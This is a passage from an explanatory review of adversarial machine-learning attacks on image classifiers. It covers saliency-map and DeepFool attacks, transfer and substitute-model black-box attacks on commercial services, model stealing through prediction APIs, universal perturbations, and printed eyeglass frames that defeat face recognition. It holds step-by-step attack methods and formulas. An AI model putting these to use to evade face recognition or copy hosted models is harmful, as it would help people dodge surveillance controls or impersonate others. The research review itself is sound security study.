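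Few single pixels meet both conditions, so in practice the attack searches pairs and adds up their slopes. Papernot and colleagues give the example of a pixel with α = 5 and β = 0.1, which fails because β is positive, and another with α = −0.5 and β = −6, which fails because α is negative. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, so the pair passes with a value of 26.55. The full procedure is:

1. Compute the Jacobian for the current picture, using the logits because softmax makes the slopes too extreme.
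2. Find the pair of pixels with the highest value.
3. Set both to full brightness and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the network outputs t or the limit on changed pixels is reached. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Papernot and colleagues tried to make a classifier misread 30,000 MNIST digits as each of the nine other digits, a total of 270,000 attempts. Their attack brightened pixels and could change up to 14.5% of them. It succeeded 97.1% of the time, took less than a second per image, and changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels when it succeeded. A version that darkened pixels instead succeeded only 64.7% of the time.

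Papernot and colleagues also showed digits to 349 people online. People read 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly, and about 90% of the altered ones when the attack had changed no more than about 14% of the pixels. They concluded that people can't perceive the perturbation, but the experiment didn't test this, because it asked participants to name the digit, not to say whether it looked altered. A few dozen pixels at full brightness are not hard to see, and Papernot and colleagues found that the altered digits always had larger differences between neighbouring pixels.

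Searching every pair of pixels takes little computation on an MNIST image, which has about 307,000 pairs. An Inception v3 image has 268,203 colour values, and Carlini and Wagner estimated that each step of the search would take 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) operations. They recorded the attack as failing on every ImageNet image.

### Stepping to the nearest boundary

DeepFool looks for the smallest L2 perturbation that produces any wrong answer. For a linear classifier with two classes, there is an exact formula. Let the score be f(x) = w·x + b, with one class where f is positive and the other where it is negative. The shortest way to the boundary is straight across, at right angles to it:

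r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

The length of this step r is |f(x)| / ‖w‖. For example, if w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 10, then r is (−1.2, −1.6) and its length is 2.

A deep network has many classes and curved boundaries, so DeepFool uses a linear approximation at the current picture. For every other class, it estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between that class's score and the current class's score by the L2 size of the difference between the two scores' gradients. The attack moves the picture to the nearest estimated boundary and repeats the calculation until the label changes, usually in fewer than three rounds. It then enlarges the total perturbation by 2% so that the picture is clearly past the boundary.

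The nearest boundary may not belong to the class with the second-highest score, because a class with a larger gap can be closer if its score rises more steeply. The result is not guaranteed to be the true minimum, since each round uses only the best approximation available at that point.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured each perturbation's L2 norm as a fraction of the picture's L2 norm. On a CIFAR-10 network, the average was 0.023 for DeepFool, 0.024 for L-BFGS and 0.12 for FGSM. DeepFool's perturbations were only slightly smaller than those of L-BFGS, but it took 1.1 seconds per picture instead of more than 50. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, DeepFool's average was 0.0019, about a twenty-fifth of FGSM's average on the same network.

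The comparison puts FGSM at some disadvantage. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, so FGSM changed many images more than necessary. They also measured the perturbations in L2, although FGSM is designed for L-infinity. With an L-infinity version of DeepFool, its advantage on MNIST and CIFAR-10 fell from 3.5–5 times to 2–3 times. DeepFool's perturbations were not minimal either, since Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack later found ones about a third as large on ImageNet.

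Still, a better estimate of the minimum perturbation can change a conclusion about robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, then measured its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. The FGSM measurements overstated the benefit and missed an early loss of robustness that the DeepFool measurements showed.

### Images that mean nothing to people

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, asked whether a network would confidently recognise an object in a picture that shows nothing. They made such pictures with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best picture so far for each class. In each round, the algorithm copies one of these pictures, changes the copy at random, and runs it through the network. If the network gives the copy a higher probability for some class than it gave that class's current best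 picture, the copy replaces that picture. This method needs the network's output probabilities but not its gradients.

The researchers described pictures in two ways. In the direct version, each pixel has its own number and the picture starts as random noise. In the indirect version, a small formula computes every pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes.

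Both versions easily fooled an MNIST network, which was 99.99% confident that patterns of static were digits. An ImageNet network was harder to fool. After 20,000 rounds of direct evolution, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, though pictures for 45 classes reached 99%. The indirect version reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. People who were told the intended label could sometimes see a connection, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. A University of Wyoming art competition accepted and exhibited some of the pictures.

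Unlike a perturbed image, a fooling image has no original, so the attacker has no correct label to change and no distance from an original to limit. The network's mistake is its confidence. A perturbed image of a pig still looks like a pig, so "pig" is still the right answer. Given a picture of static, the network should spread its probability over many classes or, if its designers have provided for it, answer "none of these".

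Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the way classifiers divide up the space of possible pictures makes them confident about unrecognizable ones. Training teaches the network to separate the classes, but the region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the part that contains photographs of starfish. A picture deep inside that region gets a confident label even if it resembles no photograph.

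Goodfellow and colleagues replied that evolutionary algorithms weren't needed to fool a network, except perhaps on ImageNet. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to an MNIST network, and it gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of them. Getting a chosen class takes slightly more work, because networks tend to put noise in only a few classes. On CIFAR-10, adding one gradient step to the noise produced the chosen class 75.3% of the time on average.

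Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the networks with an added "fooling image" class. On MNIST, after 15 rounds of retraining, evolution still found new fooling images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the network may have learned to detect the style of images made by formula more than their lack of meaning. It also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula into the new class.

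### How the methods compare

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, including most of those above, and allowed each up to 2,000 passes through the network per picture. An attack scored 100% if it always matched the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found. For L-infinity on CIFAR-10, the best attack scored 97.6%, the basic iterative method 94.6%, FGSM 62.9% and DeepFool 46.8%. The basic iterative method, the simplest iterative attack, is therefore still close to the best when given enough computation. It used nearly all its allowance, taking about 1,000 steps where Kurakin and colleagues had used 10 or 20, while DeepFool stopped after roughly 130.

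The results in this table come from the original papers, which used different networks and datasets, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Norm kept small | Wrong answer | Work per picture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L-infinity | Any; rarely a chosen one | One gradient | 89.4% error on MNIST at ε = 0.25 |
| Basic iterative method | L-infinity | Any or chosen | 10 gradients at ε = 8/255 | Top-5 accuracy of 31.4% on ImageNet, from 93.1% |
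| Saliency map (JSMA) | L0 | Chosen | A Jacobian and a pair search for every two pixels | 97.1% success on MNIST, changing 32 of 784 pixels |
| DeepFool | L2 | Any | Usually under three rounds, with a gradient for each class | Perturbations 0.19% of the picture's L2 size on GoogLeNet |
| Fooling images (indirect evolution) | None | Chosen class, no correct answer | Thousands of rounds for all classes together, no gradients | Median confidence of 88.1% on ImageNet |

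## Why did one perturbation fool many different models?

An adversarial example made for one model often fools others that the attacker has never seen, a property called transferability. Biggio and colleagues observed it in 2013 with their surrogate PDF detector, as did Szegedy and colleagues with networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. In 2016 and 2017 researchers measured transfer between many kinds of model and used it to attack commercial services. Transfer is also a clue to why adversarial examples exist, because if each model just had its own accidental errors, we would not expect an example made for one kind of classifier to fool another.

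### Transfer between kinds of model

In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow trained five kinds of classifier to read MNIST digits: a deep network, logistic regression (a linear model that outputs probabilities), a linear SVM, a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no tests on single pixels) and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each digit the label of the most similar training digit. The decision tree has no gradient to follow, so it needed a separate attack, which looks for a nearby branch that ends in a different label and changes only the pixels tested on the way there.

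"Transferability in Machine Learning" (2016) first tested whether adversarial examples made for one model would fool others of the same kind. It covered logistic regression, deep networks, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbor classifiers, with five models of each kind, each trained on a different set of 10,000 handwritten digits. Examples made for one logistic regression model fooled the others more than 94% of the time. For deep networks the rate was at least 49%, and examples transferred less well within each of the other three kinds.

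The researchers then tested examples made for one kind of model on the other kinds. The SVM misread 91.43% of the examples made for logistic regression, and the decision tree misread 87.42%. The deep network did much better, misreading between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which kind of model the examples were made for. A vote among all five models was still wrong on 44.14% of the logistic-regression examples. Part of the variation in these rates comes from differences between the attacks. The decision-tree attack changed the digits about a tenth as much in total as the other attacks did, so its examples were less likely to fool other models.

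Adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, but the rate varies widely. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the dataset.

### Errors transfer more easily than chosen labels

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, studied the same question on ImageNet. Using five networks and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly, they made adversarial versions for one network and tested them on the other four. Very small perturbations transferred poorly, so the team used larger ones, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 on the 0-to-255 scale. The other networks then labelled only 5 to 39% of the pictures correctly.

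When Liu and colleagues aimed for a particular wrong label, rather than any wrong label, the network under attack gave that label every time, but the others gave it for only 0 to 4% of the pictures. Making the perturbation larger didn't help.

Their solution was to attack several networks at once. The attack changes a picture to raise the average probability that four networks give the target label. A fifth network, which the attack never used, then gave the target label for 11 to 46% of the pictures, depending on which network was left out. The rate was highest, at 38 to 46%, for the three ResNets, each of which had two close relatives among the four networks attacked, and lowest for GoogLeNet, which had none. Untargeted examples made this way transferred almost perfectly, and the fifth network classified at most 6% of them correctly.

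These perturbations are large by later standards. Today's usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows a root-mean-square change of at most 4, compared with 23 for the single-network attacks and about 30 for the targeted attacks on four networks.

Liu and colleagues also sent their pictures to Clarifai, a company that sold image recognition, without knowing its model, training data or list of labels. Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the real content for 57% of the targeted examples made on one network and 76% of those made on four. It returned labels close to the intended target for 2% and 18%, respectively. One photograph of a pug, with "sea lion" as the target, got the labels "sea seal" and "ocean". The researchers judged for themselves which labels were close enough, because Clarifai's labels didn't match ImageNet's.

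### Training a substitute from a service's answers

Liu and colleagues already had good ImageNet networks to work from. An attacker without a suitable model or a large set of labelled pictures can get the labels from the target itself. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this using only the label that a service returned, without its probabilities:

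1. Collect a few realistic inputs, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. Ask the service to label them.
3. Train a substitute network on those labels.
4. Make a new input from each existing one by moving every pixel a small step, in the direction given by the sign of the substitute's slope for the service's label. This doubles the set.
5. Go back to step 2, and after about six rounds attack the substitute with FGSM and send the results to the service.

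If λ is the step size, F the substitute's output for the label that the service gave, and x an existing input, the new input is:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F(x))

The slopes show where the substitute's answer changes fastest, so the attacker directs queries to the places where the substitute's accuracy matters most. When Papernot and colleagues chose queries with random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn.

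Their first target was MetaMind, a company that trained deep networks on data its customers uploaded. They uploaded MNIST and, 36 hours later, received access to a network with 94.97% accuracy. Starting from 150 MNIST test digits, they produced examples that the network misread 84.24% of the time at ε = 0.3. They repeated the attack with 100 starting digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. This attack used 6,400 labels, and the network misread 78.72% of the resulting examples.

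The substitutes recognized digits poorly, with accuracies of 81.20% and 67.00%. In a similar test on traffic signs, examples from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, those from two substitutes with 71.42% accuracy, so an attacker evidently doesn't need a good copy of the target. Papernot and colleagues said the choice of architecture had a limited impact, but this is open to doubt. At ε = 0.4, the transfer rate was 75.74% from a substitute with the target's architecture, and 43 to 54% from those without convolutional layers (the layers that scan a picture for local patterns).

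They attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google in the same way, using deep networks and logistic regressions as substitutes. The table gives the share of adversarial digits that each service misclassified.

| Queries | Amazon, deep substitute | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, deep substitute | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
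| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The refinements limited each round after the third to 400 new queries and reversed the direction of the steps every few rounds. Google didn't say what kind of model it used, but Amazon disclosed in its documentation that its model was a logistic regression, the kind that had transferred most readily in the MNIST comparison.

The experiment shows that two companies' automatic training gave no protection, but it does not show that 2,000 queries would defeat a photograph recogniser in commercial use. Papernot and colleagues had trained the target models in their own accounts, on MNIST, and both services misread about 8% of ordinary digits before any attack. A change of 0.3 per pixel is also large. The method has another advantage for attackers, because a substitute has usable gradients even if the target's defence hides its own.

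### Copying the model itself

For an attack to transfer, a substitute model only has to make mistakes similar to the target's. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) instead wanted a copy that gave the same answers as the target on every input, and for simple models they could produce an exact copy.

A logistic regression with two classes outputs the probability 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where w holds one weight per input and β is a constant. The logarithm of the odds is w·x + β, so each query to a service that returns probabilities gives one linear equation. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so an attacker can recover it with d + 1 queries. For example, suppose a model with two inputs returns 0.27 for (0, 0), 0.73 for (1, 0) and 0.12 for (0, 1). The log odds are about −1, 1 and −2, so β is −1 and the weights are 2 and −1.

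Tramèr and colleagues copied a digit classifier on Amazon with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a model of census data with 1,485. Decision trees don't give equations of this kind. But the probability that a tree returns depends on which branch the input followed, so it works as a rough name for the branch, and an attacker can change one input at a time to find where the branches divide. On BigML, another hosting company, this took 1,150 queries for one tree and 4,013 for another. All four copies matched the originals on every input tested. (As with the substitute attacks, the victims were models in the researchers' own accounts.)

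The obvious countermeasure is to return only the label. Tramèr and colleagues adapted Lowd and Meek's 2005 spam-filter method to this case and still copied several kinds of model with more than 99% agreement, but some attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries. Deep networks are even harder to copy. Papernot and colleagues point out that Tramèr and colleagues used 108,200 queries on a small network with 2,225 parameters, while their own attack used 2,000 queries to train substitutes with over 100,000 parameters. These substitutes matched the target much less closely, but a looser match is usually enough for evasion.

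### Measuring the gradient with queries

An attacker can also do without a second model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimated the target's gradient from its output probabilities. To find the slope for one colour value, they raised it slightly, lowered it slightly, and compared the results:

slope ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is the attack's loss, h is 0.0001, and eᵢ means that only value i changes. Each colour value takes two queries, so one full gradient for Inception v3, which has 268,203 values, takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

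Chen and colleagues therefore updated only 128 values at a time. They also began with a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to cover the picture, so the search started with 3,072 values instead of 268,203. If the search stalled, they moved to a finer grid and concentrated on the regions where the perturbation had already changed most. They based their attack on Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack and report success rates close to it. Their reported rates are also well above those of the substitute method, which they describe as hardly workable on ImageNet.

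An attacker using ZOO needs the model's probabilities and a new series of queries for every picture, while one who trains a substitute needs only labels and can then produce any number of examples without further queries. But ZOO doesn't depend on transfer, so it may still fool a model when examples made on other models don't.

### One perturbation for most photographs

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation that would work on nearly any photograph. Their algorithm starts with an empty perturbation v and goes through a set of photographs. Whenever adding v doesn't change a photograph's label, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest further change that would, adds this to v, and shrinks v if it exceeds the size limit. It repeats the pass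 until v changes enough of the labels.

They built each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, and tested it on 50,000 others. Across six networks, the perturbations changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels. This counts any change of label, including on photographs the network had already mislabeled. A perturbation built from only 500 photographs, one for every two classes, still changed over 30% of the labels on GoogLeNet. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) mentions a later method that needed only 64 photographs.

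The same perturbations also worked on other networks. One made for VGG-19 changed at least 53.6% of the labels assigned by each of the other five networks, and the lowest rate between any two networks was 39.2%. So an attacker could prepare one pattern, add it to a photograph they had never seen, and have a fair chance of fooling a network they had never queried.

### Blind spots or linearity?

*Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) still described the fundamental reasons for transfer as poorly understood. But the main proposals make different predictions, and the experiments above test several of them.

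Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets of the input space that ordinary data almost never reach. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow also listed training data that don't represent all plausible inputs as one cause. If these blind spots were accidents of one training run, examples wouldn't transfer much, and training on some of the missing inputs would close them. The high transfer rates count against the first prediction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested something close to the second by retraining a network with universal perturbations added to about half of its training pictures. A newly computed perturbation then changed 76.2% of the labels, down from 93.7%. The figure rose to 80.0% after a second round of retraining, and no later round brought it below 76.2%.

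Some pockets of wrong answers do seem to exist. Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that five networks gave to altered versions of one photograph of an anemone fish. Inside the region where VGG-16 was correct, they found a small pocket of wrong answers that the other four networks lacked. An example in that pocket would fool only VGG-16. Such pockets may be why the smallest perturbations transfer so badly.

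The linearity argument of Goodfellow and colleagues also predicts that if networks are nearly linear, and networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, their gradients should point in similar directions and linear models should transfer best. The 94% for logistic regression fits the second prediction. For the first, Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of the gradients in each substitute with those in its target, over 10,000 digits. Their test statistic for a relationship between the two was at least 61,403, against 596 for random signs. The agreement was strongest at the centre of the picture, where the digits are, and it grew as the substitute trained. But the statistic is a poor guide to how much transfer to expect, since the substitute with the lowest score transferred best of the nine they tried.

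The prediction did worse on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles, with cosines close to 0 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction), and concluded that the alignment account fails for such models. That may go a little too far, because the measurement doesn't rule out weakly related gradients. In 150,528 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.0026. Even a cosine of 0.05 would make one network's gradient about 19 times as effective against another network as random noise, if the linear approximation holds.

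### Shared boundaries and shared features

A third proposal is that different networks have similar boundaries between classes. Two networks can have quite different gradients at a photograph and still start to misclassify it at about the same distance in the same direction. Liu and colleagues plotted this for the anemone fish, on a plane defined by VGG-16's gradient and a random direction at right angles to it. The boundaries of all five networks nearly coincided, and all five misclassified the photograph after a smaller change along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. The three ResNets made the same first mistake, "orange". Further out, the networks gave different labels, and no network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across the plane. This fits the pattern of transfer well, because networks can start to misclassify an image at the same point without giving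 it the same wrong label, but the plot covers only one photograph.

Universal perturbations allow a broader test of whether the boundaries near different photographs share weak directions. If those boundaries faced unrelated directions, no single perturbation could do much better than random noise, which would need an L2 size of about 20,000 to fool a network on most photographs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed only 2,000. To find out why, they computed the smallest perturbation that changed the label of each of many photographs and looked for directions that these perturbations had in common. A random mixture of the 100 main directions changed the labels of nearly 38% of new photographs, compared with 10% for random noise of the same size. As they had predicted, the boundaries near different photographs do share weak directions within that one network. They didn't check directly whether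 two networks share the same 100 directions, although the transfer between networks suggests a good deal of overlap.

Shared boundaries leave unexplained why separately trained networks put their boundaries in the same places. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the data causes this. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) summarises their view as being that vulnerability is a property of the dataset more than of the usual way of training. According to this view, pictures contain features that help to predict the label, but people don't use them and a small perturbation can reverse them. A network trained for accuracy will learn such features whatever its architecture, so an attacker who changes them can fool many networks at once.

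This account predicts that perturbations will transfer between architectures, and between networks trained on separate samples of the same data, and researchers have found both. It explains attacks that aim for a chosen label less well. A perturbation aimed at "sea lion" should add sea-lion features, so other networks should also label the image "sea lion", but Liu and colleagues saw this in at most 4% of cases when they attacked one network. Attacking four at once raised the rate to between 11 and 46%. Plausibly, different networks rely on different selections of these features, and only an attack on several networks has to use the ones they share. This would reconcile the account with the results, but it also weakens the prediction, since almost any rate of transfer is compatible with some amount of overlap.

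### A region that reaches in almost every direction

Salvatore and colleagues proposed a different geometric explanation in March 2026. They consider all the possible pictures to which a network gives a class, say "cat", a probability above 90%. To sample this region, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in:

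effective dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. Variances of 4, 4 and 0 give 64/32, or 2, because the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in the third.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the regions had about 3,060 effective dimensions out of a possible 3,072. Real photographs of a class had about 10 by the same measure, and about 20 by one based on the distances between neighbouring samples. The gap was also large on ImageNet, where the regions had over 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528. In CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, the regions were as large for a string of random keystrokes as for "a photo of a bedroom".

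Few points are far from a region that extends in nearly every direction. In a simplified model with ellipsoid regions, the average squared distance from a random picture to the region fell from about 500 when the region had few dimensions to about 50 when it had all 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues therefore predicted that networks with higher robust accuracy would have regions with fewer dimensions, and that regions with fewer dimensions would lie further from a random picture. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The regions of the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions. Samples from these regions mostly looked like noise, but for a few classes with the fewest dimensions, people could make out a horse, a dog or a deer.

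These are correlations, since nobody had trained the networks to have smaller regions and then checked whether they became more robust. The two measurements also overlap. Random noise spreads equally in all 3,072 directions, so if it needs only a slight change to reach the "cat" region, the samples will have a high dimension for that reason alone. The theory also concerns only one network at a time. It could explain why every picture has a wrong answer close by, but two networks could each have such regions without the same perturbation leading into both.

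## How did Sharif and colleagues fool face recognition with printed glasses?

In October 2016 Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, showed that a person wearing printed eyeglass frames could make a face-recognition network take them for someone else. The wearer controlled only their own appearance, not the pixels that the camera recorded. (The paper cites *Hidden Voice Commands*, also from 2016, as the counterpart of this work for speech.)

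The paper uses "dodging" for an untargeted attack, in which the attacker only wants the system to take them for someone else, and "impersonation" for a targeted attack, in which the attacker wants to pass as one particular person.

Sharif and colleagues also wanted the attack to be inconspicuous, so that neither a bystander nor a guard watching the camera feed would notice it. The changes could be visible as long as they looked natural. Earlier researchers had hidden faces from cameras with heavy makeup or light-emitting glasses, but people notice those. Ordinary-looking glasses also let the wearer, such as a shopper who wants to avoid tracking by stores, plausibly blame the system's failure on chance.

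### Why an invisible change can't be worn

The researchers started from a 39-layer network that Parkhi and colleagues had trained on about 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 celebrities. It had not been trained on the researchers' faces, so they could not use it to test whether they could dodge recognition. They therefore kept its first 37 layers, added a new final stage, and trained only that stage, on about 40 photographs per person. They made two networks this way, one to recognise ten people (five from the laboratory and five celebrities) and the other to recognise 143 (three of the researchers and 140 celebrities). Both identified about 97% of ordinary test photographs correctly.

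The first attacks were digital and could change any pixel on the face. Every attempt succeeded, with a mean change of only 1.7 colour levels per pixel. But when the researchers printed a perturbation and scanned it back in, the mean error was 22.9 levels, about 13 times the size of the change. That error alone doesn't show that a physical version would fail, because random errors largely cancel in their effect on a network. But there is also no practical way to apply such a faint, detailed pattern to skin.

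So the researchers confined the perturbation to a pair of thick-rimmed frames, which covered about 6.5% of the picture, and let the colours there change as much as necessary. In digital tests this worked almost as well. Dodging always succeeded, and impersonation failed only on the 2,622-person network, in about 8% of attempts. Sharif and colleagues suspect that when a network is trained to recognise so many people, the regions it assigns to some of them lie between those of the attacker and the target, so the attack has to cross several boundaries.

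### Building the pattern term by term

Let x be a photograph of the attacker, r the pattern on the frames and t the target person. The basic attack uses gradient descent to find the r that minimises loss(x + r, t). To dodge recognition, it maximises the loss for the attacker's own label instead. The frames start in one solid colour, such as yellow, and the attack adjusts their pattern in up to 300 steps. Three additions to this method make the frames wearable.

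A pattern computed for one photograph may stop working when the wearer's head turns slightly. The attack therefore adds up the loss over about 30 photographs of the attacker and looks for one pattern that works on all of them. At every step it also shifts the frames by up to three pixels and rotates them by up to four degrees, because glasses move on the face.

**Smoothness.** Cameras blur sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and such patterns also look unnatural. The attack penalises them through the total variation:

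TV(r) = Σ √((rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

Each pixel is compared with the one below it and the one to its right. A pixel that differs from them by 0.3 and 0.4 adds 0.5 to the total, and a pixel in a patch of even colour adds nothing.

**Printable colours.** A printer can produce only some of the colours that a screen can. The non-printability score of a pixel p̂ is the product of its distances from every colour p in a set P of printable colours:

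NPS(p̂) = ∏ |p̂ − p|

If the pixel matches any printable colour, one of the distances is zero and so is the product. Suppose a printer could produce only three greys, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A pixel of 0.5 would score 0, a pixel of 0.52 would score 0.42 × 0.02 × 0.38, or about 0.003, and a pure white pixel (1.0) would score 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.045. To find the colours their printer could produce, the researchers printed a palette covering a fifth of the colour space and photographed it. This gave more than 10,000 colours, which they reduced to 30 representative ones to save computation.

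The score of the whole pattern is the sum over its pixels, and the full attack minimises:

Σ loss(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The sum runs over the photographs in X. The researchers set κ₁ to 0.15 and κ₂ to 0.25. These values worked, but each run took too long for them to try many others. With 30 photographs, a step took about 53 seconds on a laptop, so 300 steps took more than four hours. Printers also shift even the colours they can produce, so before printing, the researchers replaced each colour with the one that would look closest to it when printed.

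### Three people and two networks

Sharif, Sruti Bhagavatula and Lujo Bauer, the first three authors, wore the glasses themselves. They printed the patterns on glossy paper with an ordinary inkjet printer, for about $0.22 a pair, cut them out and stuck them to real frames. Each person stood at a fixed distance from a camera in a room without exterior windows. They kept a neutral expression and moved their head slightly while the camera took 30 to 50 photographs per session. The researchers chose the impersonation targets at random.

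The last column of the table counts only photographs in which the network's confidence in the target exceeded a threshold, explained below.

| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Bauer | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | Bhagavatula | 97.22% | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | Sharif (larger frames) | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
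| 143 people | Bauer | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Bhagavatula | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

When Sharif wore the standard frames, the ten-person network still recognized him in every photograph. He was the only person in its training data who wore glasses, and the researchers suspect that it had learned to associate glasses with him. To avoid recognition in 80% of photographs, he needed more conspicuous frames that covered 10% of the picture.

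Two of the six impersonations worked in only about one photograph in six. That rate might be enough to open a door that allows unlimited attempts, but it would be little use against a system that locks after a few.

A real system would usually reject any match below a certain confidence. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.85 for the ten-person network and 0.90 for the other. At 0.85, the ten-person network accepted 92.31% of genuine photographs and made no false matches when nobody was attacking it. The thresholds nearly halved Bauer's success rate at impersonating Jovovich and stopped the two weak impersonations completely, but they did not affect the two perfect ones. A threshold does not help against dodging, because a rejected match also leaves the dodger unrecognised.

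These percentages count photographs from single sessions, and each wearer had only one target per network. They show that such glasses can work, but are little guide to how often a random attacker could pass for a random target. Sharif and colleagues also didn't report how often the networks misidentified the three wearers in ordinary glasses, so it is unclear how much of the dodging the pattern caused.

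### A commercial service and a face detector

The paper's other two experiments were digital only. The first was a black-box attack on Face++, a commercial service that lets customers train a recogniser on their own photographs. The researchers trained it on the same ten people. For each query, Face++ returned the three most likely names with confidence scores, and the researchers used these to improve the glasses.

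The method, particle swarm optimisation, keeps a group of candidate patterns, here 25. In each round, every candidate moves towards the best pattern it has found so far and the best that any candidate has found, with some randomness added. A pattern's score is the target's rank multiplied by the ratio of the top confidence to the target's. A target in second place with a confidence of 20, behind someone with 60, scores 2 × 3 = 6, and a successful impersonation scores 1, the lowest possible. If the target isn't among the three names, the score can't be calculated, so the attack first tries to impersonate someone who is, which may bring the target into the list.

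All four impersonations succeeded in all three runs, after 25 to 134 queries on average. Face++ allowed 50,000 free queries a month, so that limit would not have stopped the attack. But the system could recognise only ten people, which made impersonation easier because a misidentified face could be matched to only nine others. Dodging was easier still, and randomly coloured glasses were enough for several photographs.

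The second experiment tried to stop the software from finding a face at all. The Viola-Jones detector, then the most popular, puts each part of a picture through a series of tests and rejects it as soon as it fails one, so an attacker has to fool only one test. Each test adds up yes-or-no answers, which have no useful gradient. The researchers replaced the sudden jump from no to yes with a smooth curve and followed its gradient.

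This hid 19 of 20 faces, but with a mean change of about 16 levels per pixel, which was easy to see. When they first added accessories such as glasses, a blond wig, bright contact lenses and a winter hat, they hid all 20 with a mean change of about 3. (A wig and a winter hat might attract attention by themselves, of course.)

### Glasses modelled on real designs

The 2016 paper listed two main limitations: the photographs covered a narrow range of lighting and distances, and nobody had tested whether people would find the glasses suspicious. The same four researchers worked on both problems in a preprint, *Adversarial Generative Nets*, posted on 31 December 2017. The final version is Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019), *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*.

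No formula defines what makes glasses inconspicuous, so Sharif and colleagues trained a neural network to learn it from examples. They collected 8,340 pictures of real glasses from the web and transferred the colours and textures to one standard frame shape. They then trained two networks against each other, as a generative adversarial network. The generator turned 25 random numbers into a frame pattern, and the discriminator was trained to distinguish generated patterns from real ones. The generator was also trained to make the face recogniser fail. The real designs in the training data had already been adjusted to printable colours, so the generator learned to produce printable colours too.

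For the physical tests, the same three people wore 3D-printed frames with the patterns stuck to the front, and moved their heads up and down, left and right, and in a circle. The researchers tested four networks, two based on Parkhi's and two on a smaller design called OpenFace. The new glasses dodged recognition in 97% of video frames on average, against 67% for the 2016 method. For impersonation the averages were 68% and 31%. (The paper also prints 70% for the new method, but its individual results average 68%.)

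The impersonation figures overstate how well the new method works. When a target proved too difficult, the researchers picked another at random, and they went through 22 targets for the 12 combinations of wearer and network. They seem to have tried the 2016 method only on the targets they settled on. With confidence thresholds applied, the new method's average success rate falls to about 37%, and four of the 12 combinations drop to zero.

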